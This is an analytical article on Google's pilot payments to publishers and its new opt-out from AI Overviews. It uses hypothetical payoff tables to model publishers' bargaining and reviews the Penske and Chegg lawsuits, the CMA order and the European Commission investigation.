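Until June 2026, publishers' bargaining power was weakened because they had no good way to keep their pages out of AI Overviews while staying in Google Search. Apart from leaving Search, they could add a "nosnippet" instruction to each article, which stops Google from showing any extract. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned in 2019 that showing only titles, web addresses and thumbnail images would cut clicks by 45%, according to Digiday's report on Google's evidence to British lawmakers.

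Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, told Digiday that Google's opt-out tools were "deliberately weak". Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, said Google had deliberately kept the subject unclear so that publishers would not block it. Both spoke before the new control existed, and neither was discussing the pilot.

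Google announced the control, a switch in Search Console, in June. On the same day, the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to give publishers more control over their content in AI search and more information about how that content is used, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*. Google said it would offer the switch worldwide after testing it in Britain.

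A site that opts out loses visits from AI Mode and AI Overviews, in Discover as well as Search, though Google says opting out does not affect the site's ordinary ranking. MediaPost reported that Google may still use the site's pages for other purposes in Search, such as helping its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. A pilot member that opted out could presumably earn money only from the Gemini app, which has its own setting.

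The switch also requires publishers to trust Google, because Google still crawls their pages for ordinary search and they can't inspect what happens to the text afterwards. Digiday suggested that only separate crawlers for search and AI might give publishers confidence, because they could then block one and admit the other themselves.

Most sites that opted out would lose much more money from the drop in visits than from the missing pilot payments. Suppose a site earns $10,000 a month in ad revenue, half of it from Google visits. If links in AI answers supply 8% of those visits, about the share of clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured for links inside Overviews, opting out would lose the site $400 a month. Losing a payment of 0.1% would add at most $10 to that. Buttle suspected that Google was arranging its news deals to keep access to content once regulators gave publishers the right to refuse.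 But a payment this small would do almost nothing to keep a site from opting out, because the visits already give it a far stronger reason to stay.

How much Google loses when a publisher opts out depends on what other pages it can still fetch. In the earlier example of three pages, A and B supplied the same fact and C supplied another. C has bargaining power because the answer would lose 6 of its 10 points without it. The answer would lose nothing if only A or only B opted out, so they could threaten a loss of 4 points only by leaving together.

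Even two sites would find it difficult to leave together. The next table shows hypothetical monthly earnings from searches for a baking tip that only two sites have published. If both stay, an Overview shows the tip and each site earns a little from the remaining clicks. If one leaves, the Overview still shows the tip and links to the other site. If both leave, Google can no longer base an answer on either page, and more searchers have to open one of them.

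| | Other site stays | Other site opts out |
|---|---|---|
| This site stays | $30 | $50 |
| This site opts out | $10 | $80 |

Each site earns the most when both opt out and the least when it opts out alone. If *p* is the probability that the other site opts out, a site's expected earnings are 10 + 70*p* dollars from opting out and 30 + 20*p* dollars from staying in. Opting out is better only when *p* is above 0.4.

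Two owners who know each other may manage that, but it is much less likely when many publishers report the same fact. In the study of war news by Mobius and colleagues, the average cited fact or comment had about 22 publishers. If each of the other 21 independently had a 90% chance of leaving, the chance that all 21 would leave is 0.9²¹, or about 11%. With the same payoffs, the remaining publisher would do better to stay.

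Payments to a few publishers could make joint action even harder, so publishers outside a scheme have reason to care what Google pays those inside it. In the two-site example, Google could offer one site $31 a month to stay. That site would then earn at least $61 by staying, and would do better to stay whatever the other did. Knowing this, the other site would also stay, earning $30 with no payment from Google. Google would keep both pages for $31, and each site would earn less than the $80 it could have had. There is no evidence that Google selects pilot members this way, and payments of $5 or $10 a month are probably too small to have this effect.

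A collective licence like the one the RSL Collective proposes would avoid the problem by letting one body refuse on behalf of many sites. Bannister instead suggested that publishers block other AI companies on a large scale. He thought this would expose how concentrated Google's power is and might push it to make concessions, but called it "a long game" that was unlikely to start soon.

### The "legal fig leaf" and the legal record

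Calling the pilot a legal fig leaf implies that Google pays small sums mainly so it can tell courts and regulators that it pays. This would make sense only if a voluntary payment scheme could help Google in a legal or regulatory proceeding. Three proceedings deal directly with publishers and AI answers.

| Proceeding | Latest known state | What it asks about payment | What the pilot could contribute |
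|---|---|---|---|
| Penske Media and Chegg lawsuits, United States | A judge dismissed both on 30 September 2026 | Whether Google's use of content without payment breaks antitrust law | Nothing so far, since Google won without it |
| CMA order, United Kingdom | In force since June 2026 | No payment duty in the reported terms, which concern control | Little, since a payment is not an opt-out |
| European Commission investigation | Open in October 2026 | Compensation, and whether publishers can refuse AI use | Some evidence that Google pays, for selected sites |

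Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, and the education company Chegg sued Google in 2025. Chegg alleged that Google had scraped its teaching material and used it to produce competing answers. Penske objected that Google also took content for its AI answers from any site it indexed for ordinary search, with no way to opt out, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026). The companies argued that in a competitive market Google would have to pay to republish their work or train AI on it. Google answered that it had no duty to index their content on the terms they preferred, according to Abu-Fadel's *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

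Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the cases at an early stage, when a court asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if the plaintiffs' claims were true. The size of the traffic losses was therefore not at issue. Abu-Fadel notes that the pilot was not part of the ruling either.

The central claim was reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company makes a partner supply one thing to receive another. In this case, the alleged exchange was publishers' content for AI in return for search traffic. Mehta found that the publishers had described only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). He added that sending traffic to sites that offer free content is "simply how a general search engine works".

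The plaintiffs' tying and attempted monopolisation claims also failed. A tying claim accuses a company of forcing customers who want one product to take another, so it requires two separate products. The plaintiffs had not shown that search and AI answers were separate, 久遠 (2026) reported in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, an article on the Japanese site Media Innovation. Mehta found their definition of the market too vague to support the attempted monopolisation claim. He did not rule on their state-law claims.

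In 2024, Mehta had ruled in the US government's case that Google broke antitrust law in search. In the publishers' cases, he wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose content Google repurposes without paying, but that antitrust law could not replace legislation on the economic harm that innovation may cause. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) notes that this leaves the dispute over compensation unresolved.

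In *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, Rao (2026) describes the ruling as publishers' second major court defeat over AI Overviews in 2026, because a judge had already dismissed a similar suit. Abu-Fadel dates the earlier ruling to March and also attributes it to Mehta. Penske and Chegg can appeal. So far, the pilot has given Google no visible legal protection in the United States, and Google did not need any against these claims.

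Mehta did not decide whether Google's use of the articles infringes copyright. When Google told British lawmakers that it would pay for access but not for training, Coffey called its willingness "mostly immaterial". In her view, the law should require payment for training, whether or not Google wants to pay. Her remarks predate the reports on the pilot, but her point about training applies to it because the pilot pays only for grounding and so could not settle a claim over training, even for its own members.

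The pilot might help publishers in an American copyright case. Courts deciding whether a use is fair consider its effect on the market for the original work, which can include the market for licences. A publisher could cite the pilot as evidence that Google is able to value pages used in AI answers and pay for them. Google could respond that it chose to reward websites and never bought a licence. Its wording is consistent with that response, since it describes the pilot in terms of rewarding content and partnerships. It similarly avoided the word "licensing" for its news deals.

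In Britain, the CMA had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for how Google runs that business. Abu-Fadel describes the resulting requirement as a right to opt out of generative search features without losing visibility in ordinary results. Google responded with the Search Console switch. The pilot has no obvious role in meeting the order, because paying publishers would not give them an opt-out. Buttle had predicted that Google would give publishers this kind of control only after "a long and protracted fight", but the order came about six months after he wrote.

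The pilot could be most useful to Google in the European Union. The European Commission opened its investigation after a complaint by the Independent Publishers Alliance, according to Buttle, and is looking at compensation as well as control. Google could present the pilot as proof that it is working out how to pay websites. That argument would be weak for publishers Google has not invited, and the pilot's roughly 100 members are a very small part of the web. For the press, Google has a more convincing example in Extended News Previews, which has thousands of European members. If the Commission decided that Google owed publishers compensation, it would need a rule for who qualifies and how much they get, and the pilot provides neither in a form outsiders can check.

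The timing is compatible with a legal motive. Google began the tests in autumn 2025 at the earliest, after Chegg had sued and shortly before the Commission's investigation became public. Erickson mentioned the scheme in one sentence in June 2026, the month of the CMA's order. However, Google ran the pilot for months without explaining it to anyone outside the company, which would be odd if the pilot was meant to deflect legal criticism, unless Google was telling regulators in private. Google also has a commercial reason to pay, because its AI answers need fresh and accurate pages to draw on.

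The legal record therefore doesn't establish why Google started the pilot. Google's defence in Brussels may provide better evidence. If Google relies on the scheme there while keeping membership at about 100 and the rates secret, that would support the critics' interpretation. Opening the scheme to any site whose pages Google uses would make that interpretation much weaker.
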